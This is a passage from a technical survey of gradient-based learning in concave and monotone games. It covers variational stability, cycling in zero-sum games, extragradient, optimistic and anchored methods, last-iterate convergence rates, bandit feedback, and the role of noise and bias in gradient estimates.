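⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ ≤ −λ|v(x) − v(y)|².

In a cocoercive game, the gradients can differ between two profiles only if the inner product is negative. When both players receive −½(x_1 + x_2)², the condition holds with λ = ½, although every profile on the line x_1 + x_2 = 0 is an equilibrium. The condition fails when one player receives x_1x_2 and the other receives −x_1x_2, because the inner product is always zero while the gradients change. For cocoercive games with unbounded action sets and at least one equilibrium, the paper shows that constant steps drive the squared length of v(x) to zero faster than 1/T. This quantity measures how steep the players'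 payoffs are, not how far play is from equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that play reaches a "sharp" equilibrium in finitely many steps. At such an equilibrium, every feasible move lowers the mover's payoff at a rate bounded away from zero. In the game with payoffs −x_i² + 3x_ix_j on [−1, 1], both players' gradients at the corner (1, 1) equal 1 and point outward. Players who start at (0.5, 0.5) with a step of 0.1 raise their actions by 10% each round and reach (1, 1) exactly in the eighth round.

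### Strictly concave payoffs are not enough

When Rosen's condition fails, gradient play can miss the equilibrium even if every payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action. Let three players sit in a circle and choose numbers between −1 and 1, with payoffs

u_i = −x_i²/2 − 3x_i x_(i+1),

where player 3's neighbour is player 1. Each payoff has a second derivative of −1 in the player's own action.

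The only equilibrium is (0, 0, 0). Player i's best response is −3x_(i+1), clipped to [−1, 1]. If any action were nonzero in equilibrium, all three would be, and each would have the opposite sign to the next around the circle. This is impossible with three players.

Gradient play does not converge to this equilibrium. The payoff gradient is −x_i − 3x_(i+1), and its Jacobian has eigenvalues −4 and 0.5 ± 2.6i. The eigenvalue −4 applies to changes that move all three actions together, which die out quickly. The complex pair applies to changes that sum to zero, and its positive real part makes play spiral outward. With a step of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 8 per cent per round. Players who start at (0.1, −0.1, 0) reach the edge of the action sets within 30 rounds and keep circling.

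Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that if gradient play in a concave game converges, with suitable step sizes, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium in the circle game is the origin, so play cannot converge to any other point. But the origin repels play from every nearby start except those where all three actions are equal. If the players use steps that shrink like 1/√t, each still has vanishing regret, because the regret bound holds whatever the others do.

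Gradient learning diverges in this example because the coupling between players is too strong. If the coefficient 3 is replaced by a positive number k, the real part of the complex eigenvalues becomes k/2 − 1. When k < 2, the game is strongly monotone and the path spirals inward. When k > 2, the path spirals outward, so no choice of weights can satisfy Rosen's condition, which would imply convergence.

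When Rosen's condition fails, convergence can also depend on the players' relative speeds. In the original game with k = 3, suppose that player 2 adjusts ten times as fast as player 1, and player 3 a hundred times as fast. The eigenvalues of the continuous dynamics then all have negative real parts, so play that starts near the origin converges to it. In a game that satisfies Rosen's condition, continuous-time gradient play converges at every ratio of speeds.

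Play cannot spiral outward in this way when two players each choose one number and both payoffs are strictly concave. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian then sum to a negative number, so an unstable equilibrium must have one positive and one negative real eigenvalue. The origin is such an equilibrium in the game with payoffs −x_i² + 3x_ix_j, and play that leaves it ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which are also equilibria.

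### Variational stability

The distance argument never uses the whole of strict monotonicity. It compares each profile x with the equilibrium and not with every other profile. Mertikopoulos and Zhou turn the part that the argument needs into a definition. A point x* is variationally stable if

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ < 0 for every x near x* other than x* itself,

and globally variationally stable if the inequality holds for every other x in the action sets. The gradients, taken together, must point towards x*, but they may vary in any way that respects this.

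Every strictly monotone game with compact action sets has a globally variationally stable equilibrium, and the converse fails even for concave games. Suppose that two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and player i's payoff is −x_i²/2 + 0.9x_i x_j². The gradient is −x_i + 0.9x_j², and the inner product with x* = (0, 0) is

−x_1² − x_2² + 0.9x_1x_2(x_1 + x_2).

The last term is at most 0.9(x_1² + x_2²), so the expression is negative everywhere except at the origin. At (1, 1), the Jacobian has rows (−1, 1.8) and (1.8, −1) and an eigenvalue of 0.8, so the game is not monotone. No weights make it diagonally strictly concave either, because the product of the two off-diagonal entries exceeds the product of the diagonal ones. Gradient play still converges to the origin from every starting point if the steps are small.

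Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove this for dual averaging methods. In the basic version, each player keeps a running total of their gradients, multiplied by the step sizes, and plays the allowed action nearest to that total. Other versions choose the action by a different rule, as the exponential-weights method for finite games does. With exact gradients and a globally variationally stable equilibrium, the last iterate converges for step sizes proportional to 1/t^β with 0 < β ≤ 1. They also prove convergence with noisy gradients under further assumptions.

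A set of equilibria can also be variationally stable. If a game has a concave potential, its whole set of equilibria is globally variationally stable, and gradient play converges to the set. The game in which both players receive −½(x_1 + x_2)² has such a potential, so gradient play converges in some games that are monotone but not strictly monotone.

The local definition is useful in games with several equilibria, where no global result is possible. If x* is variationally stable, play converges to it from a close enough start with small enough steps. The matrix test has to hold only at x*, so x* is stable if the symmetrised Jacobian is negative definite there for moves that stay within the action sets. In the game with payoffs −x_i² + 3x_ix_j, both corner equilibria are variationally stable because the gradients near each corner push play into it. Both corners still fail the matrix test,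 because the test does not include this first-order effect.

In finite games with randomised actions, a profile is variationally stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviated alone would do worse. An equilibrium in which players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, is therefore never variationally stable.

### Limits on learning in concave games

Gradient play does not find an equilibrium in every concave game. Two kinds of result limit the search for a rule that does, one based on what the players know and the other on computation.

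Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled rules, in which a player may react to everyone's actions and to their own payoff function, but not to the other players' payoff functions. Gradient ascent is one such rule. They proved that no smooth, deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games. The games in their examples are finite games with randomised actions, and these games are concave.

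The core of the proof needs only three players, who each choose the probability of playing one of two moves. Payoffs are linear in a player's own probability, so v_i depends only on the other two players' probabilities. At any profile where v_i = 0, player i is indifferent, and the other players could have payoffs that make the profile an equilibrium, in which case the rule must leave it unchanged. Player i does not know the others' payoffs, so player i's probability must stay fixed wherever v_i = 0.

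Near an equilibrium, player i's movement is therefore c_i v_i to first order, a multiple of the gradient v_i. Because v_i does not depend on x_i, the Jacobian of the dynamics has zeros on its diagonal, so its three eigenvalues sum to zero. At least one of them is real. Except in the borderline case where this eigenvalue is zero, at least one of the three has a positive real part, so the equilibrium is unstable whatever the multiples c_i are.

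The impossibility result depends on smoothness and determinism. *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) summarises it as covering every uncoupled rule, "deterministic or stochastic", which is too broad without limits on how much players remember. Bervoets and colleagues list Foster and Young's regret testing, which converges in any two-player finite game, and an extension that converges in almost every finite game with more players. Under these rules, a player whose regret is too high draws a new strategy at random, so the search for an equilibrium is blind and can take a very long time.

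The limit on computation applies even to players who pool everything they know. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each action set is a box and each payoff is a bounded-degree polynomial that is strongly concave in the player's own action. PPAD contains problems whose solution exists but may be hard to find, such as locating the far end of a path through an exponentially large graph given only its start.

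A two-player game with concave payoffs can contain such a problem. Let F be a continuous map from a box to itself. One player chooses x and receives −|x − y|², and the other chooses y and receives −|y − F(x)|². Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own action. At an equilibrium, x = y and y = F(x), so finding an equilibrium means finding a fixed point of F. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that this is PPAD-hard even when F is a polynomial map of constant degree, and they build their hard games from such maps.

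If a learning rule with easily computed steps came close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every concave game, it would therefore solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Researchers don't expect such a rule to exist. The same paper also shows that finding approximate equilibria of general concave games is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding approximate equilibria of finite games. These results don't affect strongly monotone games with smooth payoffs, where the geometric rate applies.

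### Testing a game for monotonicity

Checking monotonicity takes a single eigenvalue calculation for quadratic payoffs, but is NP-hard in general. Leon and colleagues, who proved the hardness result, also gave a method in December 2025 that often succeeds in practice when the payoffs are polynomials and the action sets are defined by polynomial constraints.

Let S(x) be the average of the Jacobian at x and its transpose. The eigenvalue test for monotonicity amounts to yᵀS(x)y ≤ 0 for every allowed x and every vector y of length one. For polynomial payoffs the left side is a polynomial in x and y together. One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. In the duopoly,

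−yᵀSy = 2y_1² − y_1y_2 + 2y_2² = 1.5(y_1² + y_2²) + ½(y_1 − y_2)²,

which recovers μ = 1.5 at a glance.

Leon and colleagues automate this. They look for the smallest number λ such that λ − yᵀS(x)y equals a sum of squares plus terms that are nonnegative because of the constraints on x and y. Any such λ is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of S(x) over all profiles, so the game is monotone if λ is zero or less. For a fixed maximum degree of the squares, finding the smallest λ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. As the maximum degree increases, the bounds never get worse and converge to the largest eigenvalue.

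If S(x) is negative definite at every profile, a certificate of some finite degree exists. Leon and colleagues call these games strictly monotone, but with compact action sets this is equivalent to strong monotonicity. The required degree may be large and isn't known in advance, so failing to find a certificate at a given degree doesn't show that the game lacks the property. Leon and colleagues certified a two-player game with degree-four payoffs and two-dimensional action sets in about 0.05 seconds. The amount of computation grows quickly, and problems of degree four or six are practical only with up to about a dozen variables.

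The same approach can find the nearest game that passes the test at a given degree. Leon and colleagues apply it to a zero-sum game in which one player forgets earlier moves, and which has no Nash equilibrium. Its payoff contains the term 10x_1x_2, whose two variables the same player controls, and removing that term makes the game monotone. The program removed it but also shifted every other coefficient by 10. Their measure of distance counts only the largest change, so the other changes do not increase the distance. A seller or regulator who wanted a monotone approximation to a real market would need a measure that penalises the extra changes.

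Leon and colleagues also prove that almost all monotone polynomial games of a given degree have a negative definite S(x) everywhere, so the method eventually certifies them. "Almost all" refers to games with randomly drawn coefficients, but games of practical interest often have special structure. For example, S(x) is zero at every profile in every two-player zero-sum finite game. This immediately certifies that the game is monotone, but does not guarantee that the last iterate of gradient play converges.

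## Cycling in merely monotone games, and the methods that stop it

Gradient play converges under Rosen's condition because the players' payoff gradients, taken together, point towards the equilibrium. In a merely monotone game, they may be perpendicular to that direction. The simplest example is a zero-sum game in which player 1 chooses x and receives xy, while player 2 chooses y and receives −xy.

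### The cycle

The payoff gradient is v = (y, −x), and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). The inner product of v with (x, y) is zero everywhere, so the gradient is always at right angles to the line joining play to the equilibrium. In continuous time the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A step of finite length follows the tangent to the circle and ends outside it. With step size η,

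x_t+1 = x_t + ηy_t and y_t+1 = y_t − ηx_t,

and squaring and adding the two equations gives

x_t+1² + y_t+1² = (1 + η²)(x_t² + y_t²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps and 145 over 1,000. Smaller steps slow this growth, but the distance increases for any η > 0.

Limiting the actions does not make play converge. If both actions must lie between −1 and 1, players who start at (0.5, 0) with η = 0.1 reach the edge after about 140 rounds. Whenever the projection changes an action, it sets that action to 1 or −1, so play is still at least 1 away from the equilibrium. Every other step moves play farther away.

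Other no-regret rules behave similarly. Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) recall in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* that multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each action exponentially in its past payoffs, cycles towards the boundary in zero-sum games. Not every merely monotone game produces cycles. When both players receive −½(x_1 + x_2)², gradient play climbs this shared potential and converges. Play cycles in the game xy because a rise in y gives player 1 an incentive to raise x, while a rise in x gives player 2 an incentive to lower y. The incentives in the price duopoly do not oppose each other in this way, and its strong monotonicity rules out cycles for small steps.

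### What averaging achieves

The time average can approach the equilibrium while play moves away from it. With actions between −1 and 1, the sum of the two players' average regrets equals |x̄| + |ȳ|, where x̄ and ȳ are the average actions. Gradient ascent with η = 0.02 over 10,000 rounds keeps each player's total regret below 200, so |x̄| + |ȳ| is at most 0.04. This bound requires limits on the actions. If the players can choose any numbers, ȳ equals (x_{T+1} − x_1)/(ηT), and with a fixed step size the average eventually spirals away from the equilibrium too.

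Low ordinary regret is enough for this result in socially concave games such as this one, but not in every monotone game. The earlier game with payoffs −x_i² + 1.5x_i x_j is an exception. In the wider class the averages converge if *linearised* regret is low, as it is under gradient ascent with suitable steps. Monotonicity implies that, for any fixed profile z,

⟨v(z), z − x_t⟩ ≤ ⟨v(x_t), z − x_t⟩.

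Averaging over rounds bounds ⟨v(z), z − x̄⟩ by the players' total linearised regret divided by T, where x̄ is now the average profile. If this bound goes to zero, every limit point x̂ of the averages satisfies ⟨v(z), z − x̂⟩ ≤ 0 for all z. Letting z approach x̂ along the segment from any other profile gives the variational inequality at x̂, so x̂ is a Nash equilibrium.

Average strategies that are close to equilibrium do not help players who earn their payoffs round by round. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) add in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* that if no-regret play converges, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium, because a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players act independently is a Nash equilibrium.

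### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

Gradient ascent spirals outward because each player responds to the gradient at the current profile and not at the one the players are about to reach. The proximal point method uses the later gradient:

x_t+1 = x_t + ηv(x_t+1),

where x_t is now the whole profile. In the game xy this divides the distance by √(1 + η²) instead of multiplying by it. But players cannot normally compute the update, because it contains the gradient at a profile they have not reached. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, describe two workable approximations.

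The extragradient method makes a trial step and then starts again from the original point, using the gradient found at the trial point:

x_t⁺ = Π(x_t + ηv(x_t))

x_t+1 = Π(x_t + ηv(x_t⁺)).

In the game xy, away from the boundary, player 1's update becomes x_t+1 = (1 − η²)x_t + ηy_t, and player 2's is similar. The term −η²x_t moves play toward the equilibrium, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of √(1 − η² + η⁴) per update. With η = 0.1 this factor is 0.995, so the distance falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 updates.

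The extragradient method suits computation better than repeated play, because each update needs two gradients and all the players must make their trial steps together. It is also not a no-regret method. Suppose a player starts at 0, and its opponents make its payoff equal to its action x when it plays the original point and zero when it plays the trial point. The gradient at the trial point is always zero, so the player returns to 0 after each trial step. Always playing 1 would have earned 1 in every other round, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

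The optimistic gradient method, which Popov proposed in 1980, needs only one gradient per round. It uses the previous round's gradient as a guess at the next one. If x_t is the base point and g_t the gradient at the action actually played, a player

- plays a_t = Π(x_t + ηg_t−1), and
- updates the base point to x_t+1 = Π(x_t + ηg_t).

Away from the boundary, the actions played follow a_{t+1} = a_t + 2ηg_t − ηg_{t−1}. The method uses the last change in the gradient to extrapolate one round ahead, which corrects for the rotation.

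In the game xy with η = 0.1, play starts at (1, 0), with no gradient to reuse in the first round, and moves to (1, −0.2), (0.96, −0.3) and (0.92, −0.392). Its distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) rises to 1.02, then falls to 0.61 after 100 rounds and 0.006 after 1,000. Gradient ascent from the same start is 145 away after 1,000 rounds.

Optimistic gradient converges only if its step size η is small enough. In the game xy, the threshold is 1/√3, about 0.58. In *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, Hsieh and colleagues simulate this game with η = 0.7 and actions between −4 and 8. Play never settles, and its time average converges to a point that is not an equilibrium. The safe step size depends on how fast every player's gradient changes, which an individual player may not know. The paper gives two variants in which each player sets its own step size from the gradients it has seen. Both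 guarantee regret of order √T against any opponents. If everyone uses one of them in a variationally stable game, play converges to a Nash equilibrium and each player's regret stays bounded.

### Adding a concave term that fades

Another cure changes the payoffs. In Tikhonov regularisation each player subtracts (ε/2)x_i² from its own payoff, so the gradient becomes v(x) − εx and the game becomes strongly monotone with μ = ε. Gradient ascent in the game xy then gives

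x_t+1 = (1 − ηε)x_t + ηy_t.

When ε = η, this is exactly the extragradient update. The two methods coincide in this game because evaluating the gradient one step ahead has the same effect as adding a small pull towards the centre of the circle.

In most games the added term also moves the equilibrium. With payoffs x(y − 0.5) and −xy, the equilibrium is (0, 0.5), but with ε = 0.1 the players converge to about (−0.05, 0.495). The term must therefore fade to zero, but slowly enough that play can follow the moving equilibrium. In the game xy, plain gradient ascent needs η below 2ε/(1 + ε²), so the steps must shrink with ε, which slows progress. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a last-iterate rate of T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, for a fading regulariser.

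Anchoring, also called Halpern iteration, pulls each player towards its own starting point with a weight that falls like 1/t. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, combine it with optimism in a method they call accelerated optimistic gradient:

a_t = Π(x_t + ηg_t−1 + (x_1 − x_t)/(t + 1))

x_t+1 = Π(x_t + ηg_t + (x_1 − x_t)/(t + 1)).

The pull toward x_1 is equivalent to subtracting |x − x_1|²/(2η(t + 1)) from the player's payoff. Optimism already stops the spiral at a constant step size, so this term can shrink much faster than it can under plain gradient ascent.

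### Rates, and whether players keep low regret

The gap of a profile is the total amount the players could gain if each switched to its best response to the others' current actions. In the game xy on [−1, 1], the gap is |x| + |y|. Cai and Zheng compare the methods on this gap and on two kinds of regret. Ordinary regret compares a player with the best fixed action, while dynamic regret uses the best action in each round, which is a much harder standard.

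| Method | Regret against arbitrary opponents | Last-iterate gap, if all players use it | Dynamic regret, if all players use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | √T | need not shrink | can grow like T |
| Extragradient | can grow like T | 1/√T | √T |
| Optimistic gradient | √T | 1/√T | √T |
| Anchored extragradient | can grow like T | 1/T | log T |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | √T | 1/T | log T |

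The 1/√T rate is the worst case over all monotone games with equally smooth payoffs, so optimistic gradient can converge faster in a particular game, as it did in the run above, where convergence was geometric. If the payoffs are δxy and −δxy, the distance to equilibrium is multiplied by about 1 − η²δ²/2 each round. When δ is close to 1/(η√T), the players have made little progress after T rounds, and the gap is still of order 1/(η√T). With anchoring, the pull towards x_1 balances the payoff gradient at a distance of roughly |x_1|/(ηδt), so the gap is of order 1/(ηt) for any δ. Anchoring slows convergence in easy games, however. In the game xy with η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, anchored play is still about 0.001 from equilibrium after 10,000 rounds, while plain optimistic gradient is within 10⁻²⁰.

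Cai and Zheng note from earlier work that no method that chooses its actions from past gradients can converge faster than 1/T in every monotone game. They call their method "doubly optimal" because it matches this limit when everyone uses it and also has the best possible order of regret, √T, against arbitrary opponents. The first guarantee requires a constant step size, and the second requires one that shrinks like 1/√t. Each player therefore adds up the squared changes in its own gradient from round to round. If all players use the method in a monotone game, the sum stays below a known constant and the step size never changes. If the sum passes that constant, the player starts to reduce its steps. Players need upper bounds on the smoothness of the game and the size of the action sets, but they don't need to communicate. The constants in the convergence bound are large. For the game xy on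 [−1, 1] with step size η = 0.4, the theorem bounds the gap by 1,100/T, which is informative only after 550 rounds because the gap cannot exceed 2.

In strongly monotone games, the best regret against arbitrary opponents is of order log T. *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) gives an adaptive version of online gradient ascent that is doubly optimal in these games without optimism or anchoring.

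### Forgetful algorithms

Optimism does not guarantee a fast last iterate if a method keeps a running total of all past gradients. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, study such methods, which include optimistic multiplicative weights. Their hard example is a zero-sum game in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 1 loses the entry they select:

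| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

With δ = 0.01, player 1's equilibrium strategy puts probability 0.99 on row 1, and player 2's puts 0.495 on column 1. Early in the game player 2 favours column 2. Against that column, player 1 loses half a unit less per round with row 1 than with row 2, so player 1 builds up a large running total in favour of row 1. Column 1 is then better for player 2, but only by δ per round, so player 2 drifts slowly towards it. Once player 2's probability on column 1 exceeds 0.495, row 2 is better for player 1, but the running total still favours row 1 and takes many rounds to cancel. Player 2 meanwhile moves far past the equilibrium, and a new cycle begins.

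Cai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrarily small δ, the gap is still a constant after 1/δ rounds. With a constant step size, optimistic multiplicative weights therefore has no last-iterate rate that depends only on the number of actions and rounds, although it converges eventually if the steps are small. The projected optimistic gradient method avoids the problem because projection discards the excess, so a player held at row 1 starts to move as soon as its gradient changes sign. The problem remains when a squared-distance penalty replaces the entropy penalty used in multiplicative weights, so the cause is the running total, not the choice of penalty.

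Optimistic multiplicative weights has the advantage that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. The time averages of both methods converge to equilibrium at rate 1/T, so a player who needs only the average has no reason to prefer the forgetful method.

### Noisy gradients

Unbiased noise can break the plain optimistic method. In the game xy, suppose each player sees its gradient multiplied by 1 plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let γ be the step used to form the guess and η the step used to update the base point. If play is at distance d from equilibrium and the steps are small, the expected squared distance of the base point changes each round by about

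−2ηγd² + η²(1 + σ²)d².

The guess pulls play inward, while the length of the update step pushes it outward, and noise strengthens the outward push. The plain method sets γ = η, so the two effects sum to (σ² − 1)η²d². If σ exceeds 1, play moves outward on average, and smaller steps do not help because both effects shrink in proportion to η². *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (2022) gives an example with σ = 2 in which play diverges with both constant and decreasing steps, and the swings in regret grow at least linearly.

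The paper's remedy is to use separate step sizes, γ for the guess and η for the update. The inward pull is stronger than the outward push if γ is larger than η(1 + σ²)/2. With σ = 2, γ must be more than 2.5 times η.

Noise that stays the same size near the equilibrium creates a related difficulty. With equal steps and noise variance s², the expected squared distance settles near s² if the steps shrink slowly. If the steps shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum, play stops before it reaches the equilibrium. Separate steps avoid both outcomes. For example, with η_t = t^(−0.6) and γ_t = t^(−0.3), the pulls toward the equilibrium are proportional to t^(−0.9) and have an infinite sum, while the noise terms are proportional to t^(−1.2) and have a finite sum.

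Anchoring also works with noisy gradients. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, add a pull towards the starting point to an ordinary noisy gradient step. They prove that the expected gap falls like t^(−1/4) at every round t, without the players having to know in advance how many rounds they will play. Earlier methods reached that rate only when the number of rounds was known, and otherwise reached t^(−1/5) when actions were constrained. When all players use the method, each player's expected regret is at most of order T^(3/4), which is sublinear but worse than √T.

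Two errors, each of order t^(−1/4), determine the exponent. The first comes from the pull. The step size η shrinks like t^(−3/4) and the pull like 1/t, so the pull is equivalent to a concave term with strength ε of order t^(−1/4). This term moves the equilibrium, which adds t^(−1/4) to the remaining gradient. The second error comes from noise, which adds about η², or t^(−3/2), to the squared gradient in each round, while the pull removes a fraction of order 1/t. These two effects balance when the squared gradient is of order t^(−1/2), so the gradient is of order t^(−1/4).

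Time averages converge faster under the same kind of noise, at a rate of 1/√T that Fiegel and colleagues credit to Juditsky and others (2011). Kim and Alacaoglu get the same rate for the last iterate, but their method needs two gradient samples per iteration, which suits optimisation better than play. In cocoercive games, where gradient play does not cycle, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) proves a rate of log(t)/t^(1/3) for plain gradient steps with noise.

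### Learning from payoffs alone

Many players see only their own payoff and must estimate the gradient by varying their actions at random. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, combine such estimates with Tikhonov regularisation. Player i keeps a base action m_i, plays it with a small random change, forms an estimate ĝ_i of its gradient, and updates

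m_i,t+1 = Π_t(m_i,t + η_t(ĝ_i,t − ε_t m_i,t)).

Π_t projects onto a set slightly smaller than the allowed one, so that the random changes rarely cross the boundary. The base actions converge with probability one to the equilibrium closest to the origin, and the actions played converge to it in probability. One suitable schedule has η_t = t^(−0.76), ε_t = t^(−0.14) and random changes of typical size t^(−0.25). The sum of η_t ε_t must be infinite, so that the added term has time to take effect. The random changes must shrink slowly, because smaller changes increase the variance of the estimates.

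The players also keep low regret. If the equilibrium and the comparison action are both in the interior of the action sets, average regret falls slightly slower than T^(−1/4). If they may lie on the boundary, the proven rate is slightly slower than T^(−3/20). The theorem gives no rate of convergence to equilibrium, and Tatarenko and Kamgarpour describe finding one as a challenging open problem. In their simulation of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the method approaches the equilibrium while the payoff-based method of Bravo and colleagues keeps cycling.

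Work in 2025 and 2026 has largely settled the convergence rates for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, when each player draws an action from its mixed strategy and sees only the resulting payoff. Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that if neither player sees the other's actions, no pair of learners can guarantee a last-iterate gap smaller than order T^(−1/4) in root mean square. The gap for the players' average strategies can reach order T^(−1/2).

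They argue that a player close to its equilibrium strategy stops giving the other player useful information. They consider two games that differ only in the sign of a small number e, which determines the row player's equilibrium strategy. In both games, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each column half the time, which gives the row player's two actions equal payoffs. If the column player deviates by d_t in round t, the payoffs in the two games differ by about 4d_t e. Telling the games apart requires the sum of (d_t e)² over T rounds to reach some constant. If d_t falls like t^(−a), that sum is of order e²T^(1−2a), so the row player cannot detect any e smaller than T^(−(1/2−a)), and its error is of that size. The two players' errors fall at the same rate when a = 1/4.

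If only the expected gap matters, the lower bound weakens to T^(−1/3). Players can approach it by exploring in round t with probability t^(−1/3) and otherwise playing their best estimate, so the gap is large in a few rounds and small in the rest. The version that Fiegel and colleagues analyse requires both players to explore at the same time, using a shared random number.

Upper bounds have moved towards these limits. Cai and others proved a high-probability rate of T^(−1/8) in 2023, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* improved it to T^(−1/5). *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) reached t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, at every round and without shared randomness. Its fading regulariser is the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which keeps the estimates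 stable when some probabilities are small. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) obtained about the same rate for payoffs linear in each player's action over general convex sets.

The limit of t^(−1/4) no longer applies if the players can see each other's actions. Each can then estimate every entry of the payoff table separately, so the opponent's mixing no longer hides the differences between entries. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) proves a rate of t^(−1/2) in this case, the same as for averages. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also attains the best possible dependence on the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

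## Gradient estimates and the errors the theorems allow

Convergence theorems make assumptions about the players' gradient estimates as well as the game. The estimates can be very noisy, but they must have very little bias for the theorems to apply.

### Noise and bias

Let ĝ_t be the vector of the players' gradient estimates in round t. Mertikopoulos and colleagues split it into three parts:

ĝ_t = v(x_t) + U_t + b_t.

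The bias b_t is the average of the estimate, given everything that happened up to the choice of x_t, minus the true gradient. The noise U_t is the rest of the error, so its average given the past is zero. An estimate that is 0.1 too high in every round has a bias of 0.1 and no noise. If a fair coin toss in each round decides whether the estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the estimate has noise and no bias.

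The bias is the part of the error that could be predicted from the past, even if errors cancel in the long run. Suppose an estimate is 0.1 too high in odd rounds and 0.1 too low in even rounds. The errors average to zero, but each one is predictable from the pattern, so the bias is 0.1 in size in every round. The theorems limit only the size of the bias, so this cancellation does not make their conditions easier to meet.

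### The distance argument with errors in it

Players who use estimates step along ĝ_t instead of v(x_t). Projection still never moves play further from the equilibrium x*, so

|x_t+1 − x*|² ≤ |x_t − x*|² + 2η_t⟨ĝ_t, x_t − x*⟩ + η_t²|ĝ_t|².

Now take the average given the past. The noise drops out of the middle term, because x_t is already settled when the noise arrives and the noise averages to zero. What remains is

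E|x_t+1 − x*|² ≤ |x_t − x*|² + 2η_t⟨v(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ + 2η_t D B_t + η_t² M_t².

Here B_t bounds the size of the bias, M_t² bounds the mean square of the estimate, and D is the largest distance between two allowed profiles. The term with v is the pull towards equilibrium. In a strictly monotone game, it is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

Noise adds to the distance in proportion to the square of the step size, while the pull is proportional to the step size itself. Smaller steps therefore weaken the noise more than the pull. They do nothing of the kind for bias, which is proportional to the step size just as the pull is. The proof needs three sums to behave:

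- Σ η_t is infinite, so that the pull never runs out;
- Σ η_t² M_t² is finite;
- Σ η_t B_t is finite.

With step sizes of 1/t, the noise conditions hold if M_t is bounded. The bias condition holds if the bias shrinks like t^(−0.1), for example, but fails if the bias stays at 0.1.

The sum of the squared distance to x* in round t and all the remaining error terms, which have a finite total, is never negative and never rises on average. By Doob's martingale convergence theorem, this sum converges with probability one. The remaining errors shrink to zero, so the distance to x* converges too. If its limit were positive, the pull toward x* would eventually stay above some fixed positive strength. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the pull would then push the squared distance below zero, which is impossible. So the limit must be zero.

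The condition on bias is stronger than necessary. With step sizes of 1/t and a bias of 1/log t, the sum of their products is infinite, yet play still converges in a strictly monotone game with compact action sets. Outside any fixed neighbourhood of x*, the pull toward x* has a positive minimum strength, and a bias that tends to zero eventually falls below it. If the bias does not tend to zero, it need not fall below that minimum, and the argument no longer shows that play converges to x*.

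Noise prevents convergence if the step size η stays constant. Suppose each seller in the duopoly sees its gradient plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With η = 0.1, each price eventually fluctuates around 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.086. With η = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.026, but the prices take ten times as long to approach 2/3.

### What two standard theorems assume

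Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove convergence with noisy gradients under four hypotheses:

- given the past, the error in the estimate averages to zero;
- given the past, its mean square never exceeds a fixed number σ²;
- the measure of distance built into the learning rule tends to zero whenever play approaches its target, which holds for Euclidean projection and for exponential weights;
- v is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the gradients change by at most a constant times the change in actions.

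Dual averaging converges to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one if that set is globally variationally stable and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The stability condition holds in every strictly monotone game with compact action sets.

Under these hypotheses, the errors can have different distributions in different rounds, their size can depend on the current actions, and they need not be independent across players. For example, a demand shock that makes both sellers' estimates too high on the same day is harmless, provided that nobody could have predicted it.

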